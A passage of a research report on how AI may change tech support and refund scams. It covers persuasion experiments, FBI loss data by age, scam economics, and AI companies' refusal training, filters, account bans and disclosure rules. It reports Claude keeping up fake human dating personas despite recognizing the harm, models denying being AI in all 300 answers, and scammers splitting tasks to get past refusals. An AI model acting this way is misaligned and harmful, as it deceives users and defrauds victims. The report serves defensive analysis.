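Machines do much better when the other person wants the conversation to succeed. In an experiment reported in *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), a recruitment company filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The AI told applicants at the start that it was an AI, and human recruiters made all the hiring decisions.

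A direct comparison of AI and human interviewers covered 53,660 applications, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12 percent more likely to get an offer (9.73 percent against 8.70 percent), although the company's recruiters had predicted the opposite. They were also 17 percent more likely to still be in the job a month later. Given a choice, 78 percent of applicants picked the AI. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in a later version of *Voice AI in Firms*, add that the workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive. They credit the AI for covering the required topics more consistently than people did while still adapting to each applicant.

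The experiment doesn't contradict the debt study, because an applicant has good reason to keep talking to an interviewer and gives nothing up by doing so. Interviewing is closer to an opener's work. Someone who has just dialed the number on a virus warning wants help and may also answer questions willingly.

But the interviews went wrong more often than a scam center could afford. Five percent of applicants ended the call because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and the voice agent had technical problems in another 7 percent. In the previous section's example of 100 callers, losing 7 percent of those who would have paid would cost the center $350, far more than a free opener would save. A center could avoid most of this loss by sending faulty calls straight to a person, but it would then need staff ready to take them.

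### How close a debt call is to a scam call

The experiments that compared a machine with people differ in the ways that matter most for a scam call.

| Study | Medium | Request | Did people know it was a machine? | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gressel and colleagues | Text | Install a free app | No | AI |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Text | Donate part of a £1 bonus | The researchers didn't tell them | AI |
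| Choi and colleagues | Phone | Repay an overdue debt | Usually, from the voice | People |
| Jabarian and Henkel | Spoken interview | Answer questions about a job | Yes | AI |

A scam call combines a spoken conversation, a request for the victim's own money and a victim who thinks the caller is human. The debt calls are the closest match because they have the first two. The software did worse on these calls even though it had advantages that a scammer lacks. The borrowers really owed the money, the lender could damage their credit records, and the software could keep calling for a year.

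In other ways, a scam would be easier for a machine. A current voice agent doesn't have to sort every answer into seven categories, and its voice is much harder to recognize as synthetic. The lender upgraded its software five times during the study and the gap stayed wide, but the upgrades mostly improved speech recognition and understanding. The software still answered from a script, so a language model that composes its own replies is a bigger change.

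Tech support scams and refund scams may also differ in how well a machine can run them. People pay a fake technician mainly to get rid of a frightening problem, rather than out of guilt or because of a promise. The refund scam is closer to debt collection, because the victim feels obliged to give money back. If people feel less obliged to a machine, a refund scammer would lose more than a fake technician when the victim became suspicious.

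After the donation experiment, it is no longer reasonable to assume that only humans are good at getting people to give up money. Choi and colleagues had suggested that this might remain a human advantage. The experiment also replaces the 22-person trial as the main evidence that AI can be more persuasive than humans in text. Neither experiment overturns the finding that people pay less when a caller is obviously a machine. A good voice agent could probably now do an opener's job and might match an average caller at selling a cheap fake repair. There is little reason yet to think it could match a skilled closer at getting large payments.

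Machines that sound human could also make things harder for human scammers. Choi and colleagues point out that once people can't tell whether a caller is human, they may assume that every caller is a machine and cooperate less with all of them. This would also hurt honest callers, such as banks and hospitals.

### A trial that would settle it

Researchers could test this without defrauding anyone. They could recruit several thousand adults, including many over 60, who agree in advance that some calls over the next three months may try to mislead them. Each person would receive $100 to keep. Some weeks later, each would get one call asking them to send part of the money for an invented reason. A random third would be called by an experienced telephone salesperson or fundraiser, a third by a voice agent that didn't say it was an AI, and a third by the same agent, which would first say that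 it was an AI.

Comparing the salespeople with the undisclosed voice agent would show whether a machine can match a person, and comparing the two versions of the agent would show how much depends on participants believing it is human. The researchers would return any payment and explain the study as soon as the call ended. They should also screen people for distress beforehand and stop any call that upset someone, much as Gressel and colleagues did in their messaging trial. Participants would be more suspicious than usual because they had agreed to take part. This would lower the payment rate in all three groups, but the comparison would still be useful.

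If 10 percent of people paid the human callers and 7 percent paid the machine, about 1,350 people per group would be enough to detect the difference reliably. Detecting a difference as small as the previous section's 5 percent against 4.85 percent would take more than 300,000 people per group.

Only a business that makes a huge number of calls could run that test, and the Chinese lender already assigns some of its borrowers to callers at random. If it repeated its experiment with a current voice agent, there would be no invented story, and the borrowers would be deciding about their own money. This would test only debt collection, so the smaller trial would still be needed to show what happens when the caller is lying.

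Whoever runs these trials should publish the payment rates but not the conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues released only 24 example transcripts, partly because others could train more persuasive models on transcripts labeled with how well they worked.

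## Who loses money, and whether AI changes who is targeted

People aged 60 and over still lose the most money to tech support scams, but people under 60 accounted for about 86 percent of the $670 million increase in losses reported to the FBI in 2025. By making conversations cheaper, AI should make more people worth a scammer's time, so this could be an early sign that it is changing who gets the calls. Two other details fit that explanation poorly. Cheaper calls should have brought in smaller sums, but younger victims lost much larger sums than the year before, and other frauds show no comparable shift.

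### Losses by age

In 2025, people aged 60 and over filed 45 percent of the tech support complaints to the FBI and reported 49 percent of the losses, or $1.04 billion. The FBI's *2024 IC3 Annual Report* includes age tables for comparison.

| Age | Complaints, 2024 | Complaints, 2025 | Losses, 2024 | Losses, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 2,207 | 3,450 | $15 million | $48 million |
| 30–39 | 2,537 | 4,864 | $26 million | $119 million |
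| 40–49 | 2,794 | 5,182 | $48 million | $261 million |
| 50–59 | 3,584 | 5,512 | $49 million | $283 million |
| 60 and over | 16,777 | 21,333 | $982 million | $1,041 million |
| No age given | 8,103 | 7,453 | $345 million | $382 million |

In 2025, losses among people under 60 grew by $575 million, or fivefold, while those of older people grew by $58 million, or 6 percent. In 2024, by contrast, older people accounted for nearly three quarters of the growth, as their losses rose from $590 million to $982 million.

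Some complaints don't include an age, which makes this less certain but probably doesn't change the result. If those complainants had the same mix of ages as the others, older people's losses fell slightly in 2025. Younger people could account for less than half of the growth only if their losses in complaints without an age fell by at least $240 million in a single year, which is hard to believe.

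A few very large losses are also an unlikely explanation, because losses rose about fivefold in each of the three age bands from 30 to 59. The average loss per complaint rose from about $12,300 to $37,500 among people under 60 and fell from about $58,600 to $48,800 among older people.

### Why older people lose more

One age group can lose more than another because scammers reach more of its members, because more of those they reach pay, or because those who pay lose larger sums. Complaints don't separate these causes, and nobody seems to have measured what share of each age group tech support scammers reach.

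Older people don't seem easier to fool in general. According to the FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025), about 74 percent of fraud reports from people aged 60 and over in 2024 involved no loss. Relative to population, they also reported losing money less often than younger adults. They may be better at spotting fraud or more willing to report attempts that failed. In a survey by AARP (2026), an advocacy group for older Americans, 41 percent of people aged 50 and over said that fraudsters had at some time stolen their money or misused their information, compared with 35 percent of younger adults. The gap is surprisingly small, given that the older group has had decades longer for this to happen.

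Tech support scams are the big exception. People aged 60 and over were five times as likely as younger adults to report losing money to one in 2024, and the FTC found a similar ratio in 2023. The pattern predates ChatGPT. *FTC Says Protecting Older Americans is One of Its "Top Priorities"*, an Advertising Law Updates summary of the FTC's 2018 figures, listed tech support among the frauds that hit older people more often.

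Familiarity with computers may explain part of this. Someone who knows that a web page can't detect a virus will close a pop-up that claims to have found one, and someone who understands remote access won't give it to a stranger. In one case the FTC describes, an older person called the number in a fake antivirus email, and the scammers took over the person's account and wired out $50,000. But the FTC did not test whether computer knowledge makes the difference. Older people are also much less likely than younger people to report losing money to online shopping fraud, where some technical confidence would help too.

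The FTC's *False alarm, real scam* (2025) notes that people who think they are fixing a problem, rather than paying a stranger, often lose all the money they can access. A 70-year-old with a retirement account can access far more than most 30-year-olds, which helps explain why older people's losses are larger. Across all frauds, older people were nearly twice as likely to report a loss of more than $100,000. Those losses made up 5 percent of older people's loss reports but 68 percent of the money they reported losing.

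Isolation probably matters too. Scammers keep people on the phone partly so that they can't talk to a relative who would see through the story, which must be easier when the victim lives alone. Someone else filed about 16 percent of the reports about people aged 80 and over, compared with 2 to 3 percent for people in their twenties to fifties. In that oldest group, the median loss was $6,000 in reports filed by someone else, against $1,650 in all reports. Families may mostly find out when the loss is large, in which case the figures will miss many losses among people with no family to notice.

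The evidence for repeat targeting is surprisingly weak, given that scammers trade lists of past victims. In 2025 the FBI received 10,516 complaints about "recovery" scams, in which someone offers to get back lost cryptocurrency. People aged 60 and over filed 24 percent of them, the same as their share of all cryptocurrency complaints. These scammers seem to target past victims of every age, so repeat targeting may not explain much of the gap between age groups.

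### Harm beyond the money

Complaint totals measure only the dollars lost. Some victims told the FTC that they had emptied their bank accounts and their 401(k)s, the retirement accounts that many US employers offer. A 75-year-old has little chance of earning that money back. Withdrawals from a 401(k) usually count as taxable income, so a victim may also owe tax on the stolen money.

Some scammers tell people that their identity has turned up in a drug smuggling or child pornography case, and may keep them frightened for days. Shame keeps many victims quiet, and AARP notes that some see no point in reporting because the money is gone. Relatives may also take over a parent's finances, or a victim may stop trusting real calls from the bank, but complaint data can't show how common these harms are.

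Dollar totals also understate the harm to poorer people. A $500 fake repair is a tiny share of a category with $2.1 billion in losses, but it could be a month's food money for the person who paid. If AI leads scammers to poorer victims, the harm could grow a lot while total losses hardly change.

### Why an absurd story can pay

Emails offering a share of stolen riches often say they come from Nigeria, although nearly everyone has heard of that scam. Herley's *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012) explains this through the cost of labor. According to StatsChat's *Why Nigeria?* (2012), the largest cost is dealing with people who reply to the first email. Some of them realize it is a scam and drop out, and the time spent on them earns nothing. Herley calls them false positives, like healthy patients whom a medical test wrongly flags as ill.

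An absurd story drives these people away before scammers spend anything on them. According to the passage quoted in Bitdefender's *The More Ridiculous the Nigerian Scam*, a more believable email would bring in more replies and more paying victims, but less profit. Herley also showed that when potential victims are rare, scammers can profitably pursue only a small fraction of them, because scammers can't pick them out from everyone else.

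The rule behind this is short. Suppose that working on a person who has replied costs *C*, whether or not that person pays, that the scammer keeps *G* from someone who does, and that the chance of payment is *q*. The average profit is *q* × *G* − *C*, so the person is worth pursuing only if

*q* > *C* / *G*.

If a scammer spends $20 of labor on each person who replies and gains $400 from each one who pays, the scam breaks even when 5 percent of those who reply pay. If a machine does the same work for $1, the break-even rate falls to 0.25 percent.

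The same invented costs show why the best story changes. Suppose an absurd story gets 100 replies, a believable one gets 1,000, and the scammer makes $400 from each victim.

| | Absurd story | Believable story |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 100 | 1,000 |
| People who pay | 10 | 20 |
| Profit at $20 per reply | $2,000 | −$12,000 |
| Profit at $1 per reply | $3,900 | $7,000 |

The believable story becomes the better choice once a reply costs less than about $4.40 to handle. Herley shows that an absurd story can be profitable, but scammers may also have used one out of habit or by copying one another.

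Call centers in India may already be below that point. On the earlier estimates, a 17-minute call costs 85 cents to $1.53 in wages, and a $750 fake repair leaves roughly $590 to $680 after cash-out and commission. That puts the threshold between 0.1 and 0.3 percent, about the same as for the invented machine. Herley's filter hardly matters at those wages, so replacing the workers with software would do little to change who is worth talking to.

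The answer is different if persuasive callers are scarce, because time spent on a hopeless prospect could have gone to a good one. If the 24 people arrested at the Kolkata center brought in its alleged takings in one year, each made about $55 an hour for the owner, so a wasted 17-minute call cost about $16 in lost takings and the threshold was around 2.5 percent. But an owner whose callers bring in that much could hire more at $2 an hour, unless good ones are hard to find. AI should therefore change targeting most at centers that are short of capable callers, or of callers who speak the right language.

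### Checking the predictions

If software makes conversation much cheaper, Herley's rule predicts more believable stories, smaller thefts, younger and poorer victims, and scams in new languages. Older people with savings would still be the most valuable targets, so scammers would probably keep targeting them too.

Scammers' stories seem to have become more elaborate. The FTC describes scams in which a fake Microsoft alert leads to a call with a fake technician, who transfers the victim to a fake FTC official. In 2025 the FBI received about 4,700 complaints, with losses of $360 million, about people who took over accounts by posing as a bank's support staff. That story is believable because real banks do call about fraud. But large thefts by impostors were already increasing before ChatGPT. Older people reported 1,790 losses of $10,000 or more to government and business impostors in 2020,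 3,516 in 2021 and 8,269 in 2024. Nobody appears to have tracked how believable the stories are over time.

The prediction about smaller thefts looks wrong so far. The average tech support loss rose from about $40,700 in 2024 to $44,700 in 2025, and it tripled among people under 60. The FTC found that older people's reports of losses above $100,000, across all frauds, grew by 351 percent between 2020 and 2024, while their reports of losses under $10,000 grew by 39 percent. But small thefts are easy to miss, and a wave of $50 thefts might barely show up in these figures. Research cited by the FTC found that about 2 percent of victims complained in cases where the average loss was under $1,000, compared with 6.7 percent in cases where it was higher.

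Victims got younger in 2025. The FBI doesn't publish their incomes, so it is unknown whether they also got poorer, but an average loss of $37,500 doesn't suggest that they did.

The network that targeted Japan is still the best example of scammers moving into a new language. Japan also ranked third among foreign countries for complaints to the FBI in 2025, with 5,764, ahead of the UK. But that count covers every type of crime, and the FBI doesn't publish which language each scam used.

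The data clearly support one of the four predictions, and the shift to younger victims has other possible causes. If cheaper conversation had caused the shift, other frauds that depend on conversation should show it too. The table shows older people's share of losses among complaints that gave an age, calculated from the FBI's figures for the two years.

| Type of fraud | Share from people 60 and over, 2024 | Share, 2025 |
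|---|---|---|
| Tech and customer support | 88% | 59% |
| Government impersonation | 66% | 60% |
| Romance and confidence | 69% | 68% |
| Investment | 46% | 49% |

The age pattern changed dramatically only in tech support fraud. Investment fraud, where victims mention AI far more often, shifted slightly toward older people. AARP's *New FBI Report* puts older people's share of AI-related losses at 39 percent ($352 million of $893 million), close to their 37 percent share of all losses.

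A change in what the category includes might explain the drop better. The FBI called it "Tech Support" in 2024 and "Tech/Customer Support" in 2025. The written definition stayed the same, but analysts may have started putting more fake bank and cryptocurrency support cases into it. Tech support complaints that mention cryptocurrency rose from 11,129 to 17,355, which is more than half of the total increase. Younger adults are more likely to own cryptocurrency, so scammers posing as an exchange's support desk would reach more of them. This can't be the full explanation, because those complaints account for only 39 percent of the growth in losses.

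Some of the extra complaints from younger people also reflect more complete age data. The share of tech support complaints with no age fell from 23 to 16 percent, so the table now includes people who would once have left the question blank. Tech support losses that victims linked to AI came to $19.5 million in 2025, equal to only about 3 percent of the growth in losses among people under 60. AI that victims didn't notice could have played a larger part, but the pattern looks more like the result of new cover stories, or a broader category, than of cheaper conversations with victims.

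### AI-written emails sent to older people

Experiments show that AI can write a believable lure, as the first prediction requires. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), researchers sent people emails containing a link. When AI wrote the email without human help, 54 percent clicked, the same as for emails written by human experts, compared with 12 percent in a control group. Models have improved since then, so AI may well do better now. The study did not focus on older people.

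*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) tested AI-written emails on older people. The 108 volunteers belonged to either a community for older people or a computer club, both in California, and had agreed to take part in a study about emails. Each received one to three of the AI-written emails. Some clicked and saw a web page that told them about the study and asked why they had clicked.

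The trial shows that AI-written emails can fool some older people, including people interested enough in computers to join a club. It had no younger participants or human-written emails for comparison, so it can't show whether older people are more vulnerable than younger people or whether AI fools them more often than a human writer would. In a tech support scam, a click would only produce a lead, and a caller would still have to persuade the person to pay.

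### Data that would show a shift

The FBI could clear up much of the confusion by using records it already has to publish the number of tech support complaints by size of loss within each age group, with fake bank and cryptocurrency support listed separately. If losses among people under 60 still rose fivefold when only complaints about fake technicians were counted, a change in the category could not explain the increase. The FTC could provide an independent check by repeating its comparison of older and younger people for 2025, since its ratio for tech support excludes complaints to the FBI.

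Complaints cannot show whom scammers contacted. Researchers could survey a random sample of people each year, asking whether a fake technician had contacted them, whether they replied, whether they paid and how much, along with their age, income and first language. The sample would have to be large. If one adult in 100 lost money to a tech support scam each year, a survey of 1,696 people, the size of AARP's, would include about 17 victims.

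Scammers' lead lists and call logs from seized computers would show the lowest conversion rate at which a center keeps calling a group of people. If centers used to drop lists on which fewer than 2 percent paid and now work through lists on which 0.2 percent do, cheaper conversation has widened the pool of targets. The logs would also show whether the new targets were younger, poorer or speakers of another language.

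Researchers who call pop-up numbers to find out whether a machine answers could use the same calls to test Herley's rule. Some callers would mention large savings and others only a small pension, and the researchers would time how long each scammer stayed on the line. A center that pays people to answer calls should give up sooner on the callers with small pensions. If the difference in call length shrank over a few years, and shrank more where a machine answered, that would be good evidence that AI had changed who is worth a scammer's time.

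## Why refusal training misses most scam work, and what AI companies do instead

Scammers mostly ask language models for things an honest business might also want, such as translations, polite emails and staff schedules. Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests it recognizes as harmful, so it misses most of this work. AI companies rely more on finding and banning suspicious accounts. This has caught some large scam networks, but nobody outside the companies knows what share of scam networks it catches. The networks they have described mostly ran investment, romance and job scams, and no AI company seems to have publicly reported finding a tech support call center among its users.

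### What scammers ask for

In refusal training, developers show a model many harmful requests and train it to decline them and others like them. This works only if something in the request shows that it is harmful, as when someone asks for an email that poses as a bank and asks for a password.

In October 2025, OpenAI described what scam networks probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria had asked of ChatGPT. Most of the requests were simple, and many were for translation. Scammers also asked for:

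- replies to a target, written in the voice of a fake investment expert
- websites, advertisements and social media posts for invented firms
- biographies of employees who didn't exist
- work schedules, staff announcements, and desk and dormitory allocations
- help with managing the center's accounts

Lawful call centers need much of the same help. A bank's help desk might ask a model to translate "Please stay on the line while I check your account" into Japanese. A software company in Manila might want an email to sound like a native English speaker wrote it, and any call center in India that serves Americans needs a night-shift schedule. A model that refused these requests would turn away many honest users to inconvenience a few scammers.

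Earlier cases look similar. OpenAI's *Task scam* (2025) describes accounts that translated short comments between Urdu and English for a scam in which people pay to unlock fake earnings. OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes a group that wanted short comments in Japanese, Chinese and English, and OpenAI's *Operation “Wrong Number”* (2025) describes one that wrote job offers in six languages, including Swahili and Haitian Creole. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) reports that fake recruiters in Eastern Europe also gave Claude, Anthropic's model, clumsy English and asked it to make the text sound native.

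The closest case to a refund scam is a recovery scam that OpenAI described in February 2026. Scammers posed as law firms and the FBI's complaint center to charge fraud victims for supposedly recovering their money. They used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages to and from those victims. Callers who speak English would need less translation, so phone scammers might more often ask a model to write pop-ups and emails about fake renewals.

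Some requests were clearly suspicious. The recovery scammers used OpenAI's models to make a fake New York bar association card. The Cambodian network that OpenAI described in July 2026, which relied on indebted workers, made images of forged passports and legal notices. In a dating scam, a user asking for tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer". Better refusal training could stop some of the forgeries, but it can't do much to stop the translations.

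### A test of safety filters

Companies can also use a filter, a separate program that reads messages and flags harmful ones. Gressel and colleagues tested three that AI companies offer to developers: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective. The researchers couldn't ethically send real victims' messages to these services, so they had a language model write 250 week-long romance-baiting conversations. These covered the first contact and the building of trust, but not the final request for money. The model also wrote 250 conversations each for tax scams, overpayment scams and ordinary chat. The researchers counted a conversation as flagged if a filter flagged any message in it.

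| Type of conversation | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Google Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Overpayment scam | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Romance baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The researchers read the flagged romance conversations and found that every flag was a mistake, so they put the true detection rate at 0.0 percent. OpenAI's filter, for instance, had flagged a friendly joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment. A week of kind, interested messages contains little that a filter would flag, and in a real operation a person would probably ask for money later, without the model. OpenAI's and Google's filters mainly detect abusive language, which explains why they missed the other scams too.

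The overpayment result matters more for refund scams, which use the same trick. Llama Guard flagged about three quarters of those conversations, so a filter can apparently recognize this kind of scam when given the whole conversation. An AI company gets more of that evidence as a center automates more of the job on the company's servers. Using a model only to polish an email doesn't reveal the whole conversation, but having a voice agent handle the entire call would.

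Real calls would probably be harder to flag, because the researchers had the model include each scam's typical features. They didn't test tech support scams. The results don't measure how well OpenAI polices ChatGPT, because the Moderation API is a tool for outside developers. OpenAI has found romance scammers by other means.

### Where refusals still help

Refusals stop many people who ask openly, though the best evidence for this comes from hacking. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its models had consistently refused openly malicious requests from the hackers it banned. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that Claude refused nine out of ten such requests from an Iranian group building spying software, but did less well when the group split the work into smaller tasks. Neither company seems to have published a refusal rate for scams.

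Refusals probably hinder beginners more than established centers, because beginners need help with the whole plan, while a center with its own scripts needs help only with small tasks. If a refusal wastes five minutes of a worker's time at $2 an hour, the owner loses about 17 cents.

Refusals would hurt an automated center more, because a voice agent that breaks off a call may lose the victim. In the earlier example, a machine that saved $1.50 a call had to be at least 97 percent as persuasive as a person to be worth using. Even if the model was otherwise as good as a human caller, the savings would disappear if it refused to continue in more than about 3 percent of the calls that would have ended in payment. Refusals in the middle of a call could therefore protect victims more than refusals to write emails.

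Sometimes a user who is refused just does the work elsewhere. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. According to OpenAI, the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign went ahead without ChatGPT. A scam center could switch models just as easily for a translation, though perhaps not for a voice agent it had spent weeks setting up.

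### Finding the account

The clearest case of harm that no single request reveals is a network of dating apps that Anthropic uncovered. A China-based studio advertised more than 20 apps as having only human users but used Claude to play most of the profiles. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these fake profiles talked to at least 25,000 real people, who had to buy in-app coins to keep chatting. Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation showed the payments or the deception. In a few conversations that Anthropic sampled, Claude recognized the harm in its reasoning, including when users mentioned a serious illness, but stayed in character.

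Claude produced about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks. At one message every 30 seconds, a person would need nearly 20,000 hours to send that many. That is two weeks of work for about 200 people on Indian call center hours, or roughly $39,000 in wages at $2 an hour. This is better evidence that software already runs deceptive conversations in bulk than anything from the call centers. But these were text chats with people who had come looking for company, and the studio still hired real people for video calls.

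Account-level detection looks for misuse in an account's activity over time. OpenAI says it concentrates on patterns of behavior because many requests, such as translating a text or building a website, could be innocent or abusive. In the network it described in July 2026, users wrote dating profiles, translated messages about guaranteed returns, and kept records of workers' debts and fines. An honest user could have a reason for any one of these but would be unlikely to have a reason for all three.

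Looking at whole accounts helps because, when scams are rare, a filter that checks one conversation at a time can flag far more honest conversations than scams. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 on a platform is a refund scam, and a filter performs as Llama Guard did on the overpayment conversations and ordinary chats. Out of a million conversations, it would flag about 76 of the 100 scams and about 4,000 honest conversations. Banning every flagged user would remove more than 50 honest users for each scammer.

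Now suppose the company waits until an account has had 200 conversations. An honest account would have about one flag on average and a scam account about 150, so the company could easily tell them apart. The true gap would be smaller, because a shop's refund department talks about refunds all day and might set off the filter repeatedly. The false alarm rate is also uncertain, since it is based on a single flagged chat out of 250.

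Gressel and colleagues similarly recommend software for romance scams that follows a conversation for weeks and looks for quick intimacy followed by talk of investments. Detecting a refund scam would need a different signal, because the caller asks for remote access and gets to the money within one call.

Many investigations also depend on tips from outside. OpenAI began looking into the July 2026 network after a lead from WhatsApp, and Meta found activity related to the group that wrote the Japanese, Chinese and English comments. An earlier Cambodian network texted its job offers to an OpenAI investigator. Tech support scammers leave fewer traces on social networks, so tips about them would more likely come from whoever spots the pop-ups, as a Japanese nonprofit did in the case Microsoft worked on.

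When a company finds a network, it bans the accounts and usually shares what it knows. Anthropic told other AI companies about the dating apps because the studio had used their models to make pictures and to suggest replies for its human workers to use. It also told Apple and Google how the studio had hidden features from their app stores.

It is hard to tell how much of the problem these bans address. By October 2025, OpenAI had reported disrupting more than 40 networks since February 2024, a count that includes hackers and propagandists as well as scammers. Gressel and colleagues identified over 500 suspected scam sites in Southeast Asia, and the insiders they asked about AI all used ChatGPT. One network may cover several sites, and OpenAI presumably bans many accounts without reporting them. Still, the bans it has announced seem to cover only a small share of the scammers who use its products.

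### Checking business customers

Running a voice agent requires a more substantial account than typing into ChatGPT does. The agent's owner usually connects it to the AI company's models through an API, which lets software use the models directly, and pays by use. The company can ask who the customer is and what the software does. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, requires developers to get approval for how they use its models, according to ConductAtlas' *ElevenLabs Usage Policy*, a page that compares companies' terms. ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic voices and voice agents, lists customer screening among its safeguards, according to Biometric Update.

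Such checks can stop people who invent a company, but Tech Live Connect and Capstone Technologies were real companies. Either could probably have passed an identity check and described its voice agent as technical support. The check would still give police a name, and a scammer might want to avoid that.

Resellers make this harder. The dating app studio got its access through middlemen who supplied accounts in bulk, so checking the account holder would not have revealed who was using the model. Suppliers can also be useful targets for bans. In the 2025 case that Anthropic compares with the dating apps, someone offered other scammers a bot that wrote dating messages. Banning that person's account would cut off all the bot's customers, at least until they found another supplier. The fraud cases in Anthropic (2025) also include services that made fake identities.

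Honest customers will put up with checks only if they are quick and cheap. ElevenLabs says its platform runs more than three million voice agents, according to TechDefused's *ElevenLabs activates insurance policy covering actions of its AI voice agents*. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would take 500,000 hours, or about a year's work for 250 people. Companies will probably review only customers who make a lot of calls or attract complaints.

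### Disclosure rules and voice cloning

Several companies require their customers to tell people when they are talking to a machine. An archived Anthropic usage policy applies this rule to any automated service that deals directly with the public. The version from Salesforce (2025), a business software company, covers phone bots unless a human is involved. ElevenLabs' *Safety framework for AI voice agents* recommends that the agent say at the start of the call that it is a machine.

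A scammer who obeyed a rule to disclose that a caller is AI would probably lose a lot of money, since the AI callers in the loan-renewal experiment did much worse once they disclosed it. But the customer writes the agent's instructions, so a scammer can leave the disclosure out. ElevenLabs' sample instructions leave a blank where the customer fills in how the agent answers when someone asks if it is AI.

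Models don't reliably admit to being AI when asked. Gressel and colleagues instructed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to play a human, then asked them five plain questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. No model admitted it in any of the 300 answers. The researchers informed the companies in August 2025, and newer models may do better.

A company that hosts voice agents could enforce disclosure by playing a short notice, before the agent speaks, that the caller is talking to AI. In the recruitment experiment in the Philippines, where applicants knew they were talking to AI, 5 percent ended the interview for that reason, a loss many honest businesses could accept. A lender offering loan renewals might lose far more. It's also unclear how much people notice without being told. *Advancing AI voice security with ElevenLabs*, an announcement from the British government's AI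 Security Institute, lists this among the questions the institute and ElevenLabs plan to study.

ElevenLabs also describes a system that checks every call against safety criteria and shows the customer where an agent went wrong. This should help an honest company whose agent misbehaves, but a scammer would ignore the results, so the checks would protect victims only if ElevenLabs itself acted on the results.

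Voice cloning has had more public attention, and its safeguards are patchy. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of six companies took no basic steps to stop people from cloning a voice without permission. Some only asked users to tick a box, and ElevenLabs charged $5, which Biometric Update considered a weak barrier. ElevenLabs has other safeguards, including a block on the voices of hundreds of public figures and signed labels in its audio files. A phone call transmits only the sound, so the victim would never see the label.

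Tighter limits on voice cloning should help families whose relatives scammers imitate, but would do little about tech support and refund scams, which don't need a cloned voice.

### Bans, downloads and privacy

Banned groups often come back. OpenAI says large scam centers typically try to restart after a ban, changing some things to avoid detection. The fastest return in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved a service for biology researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't operate. Its operator regained access within days of a ban and was using new identities within weeks.

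Each ban still causes some disruption. A scam center with human callers can carry on without ChatGPT for a week, though its emails will be clumsier. A center that relied on a company's voice agents would be unable to answer calls until it got a new account.

Some capable models are free to download, and people can run them on their own computers with no account to ban. Anthropic found that a consultant had used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. Banning the consultant didn't affect the finished system, which ran on local models. A scam center could also set up a system that runs on local models, although a small one probably lacks the technical staff. It might instead buy a finished voice agent from a supplier, as centers already buy pop-ups and call routing.

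Scammers seem to care who might be watching. Gressel and colleagues report that managers in the Southeast Asian compounds told workers to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. The managers evidently worried less about OpenAI. If American companies caught more scammers, the managers might move to models that nobody monitors, which would make detection look more successful than it was.

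Monitoring also reduces the privacy of honest users. To find patterns in an account, a company has to keep some record of its activity and sometimes have people read it. In the example of a million conversations, reviewers would have to look at about 4,000 honest ones to find 76 scams. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want an AI company to store nothing, and some services offer this as "zero data retention". The biology researchers' service used zero data retention to hide its content. With voice agents, monitoring also affects the person who answers the phone, who never agreed to the AI company's terms.

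### People who ask ChatGPT about scams

OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT up to three times as often to identify scams as to run them. It says they use it to identify scams "millions of times a month". If that means at least two million, scammers were using ChatGPT at least about 670,000 times a month.

The estimate counts only the scam use that OpenAI recognizes. Because much scam use looks like office work, the true amount is probably higher and the ratio lower. It would be more useful to know how many people asked while on the phone with a scammer, and how many of them then hung up.

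### What a company could publish

Anthropic has already published an analysis of misuse across many accounts, though for hacking. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that it covered 832 accounts banned between March 2025 and March 2026 and that 67.3 percent of them had used AI to write attack tools. A similar analysis of scam accounts could give, for each type of fraud:

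- how many accounts the company banned, with tech support and refund scams counted separately
- whether its own monitoring or an outside tip led to them
- how long they had been active, and how many conversations they had held
- how many of the same groups it caught again within three months
- how many bans it reversed because the user turned out to be honest

These figures would still cover only the scammers the company caught. To estimate how many it misses, it could have an outside team open 50 accounts that behave like scam centers, with invented victims, and 500 that behave like lawful call centers. Only a few people at the company would know about the test. If the company banned 30 of the 50, its estimated detection rate would be 60 percent, give or take about 14 points. The share of lawful accounts banned would indicate how often it bans honest businesses by mistake.

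Police raids on call centers could help test how well AI companies' monitoring catches real scammers. Police could give the companies the account names they find on seized computers, and each company could report how many of those accounts it had banned before the raid and what the others had been doing. The larger the share already banned, the better the company's monitoring works on call centers. Police mostly find centers staffed by people, so the result might not apply to automated ones.

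## What platforms, phone companies and banks do

A scam center that loses its ChatGPT account still has its pop-ups, phone lines and money mules. Browser makers, phone companies, banks and the police can go after those, and most of what they do should work equally well whether a person or a language model talks to the victim. The main exceptions are raiding offices and wasting scammers' time. Stopping payments is probably the most useful measure, because it takes away the center's income.

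There is little good evidence on how well these measures work. Most figures come from companies describing their own products, and the companies usually count what they removed, not how many people kept their money.

### Pop-ups, search results and ads

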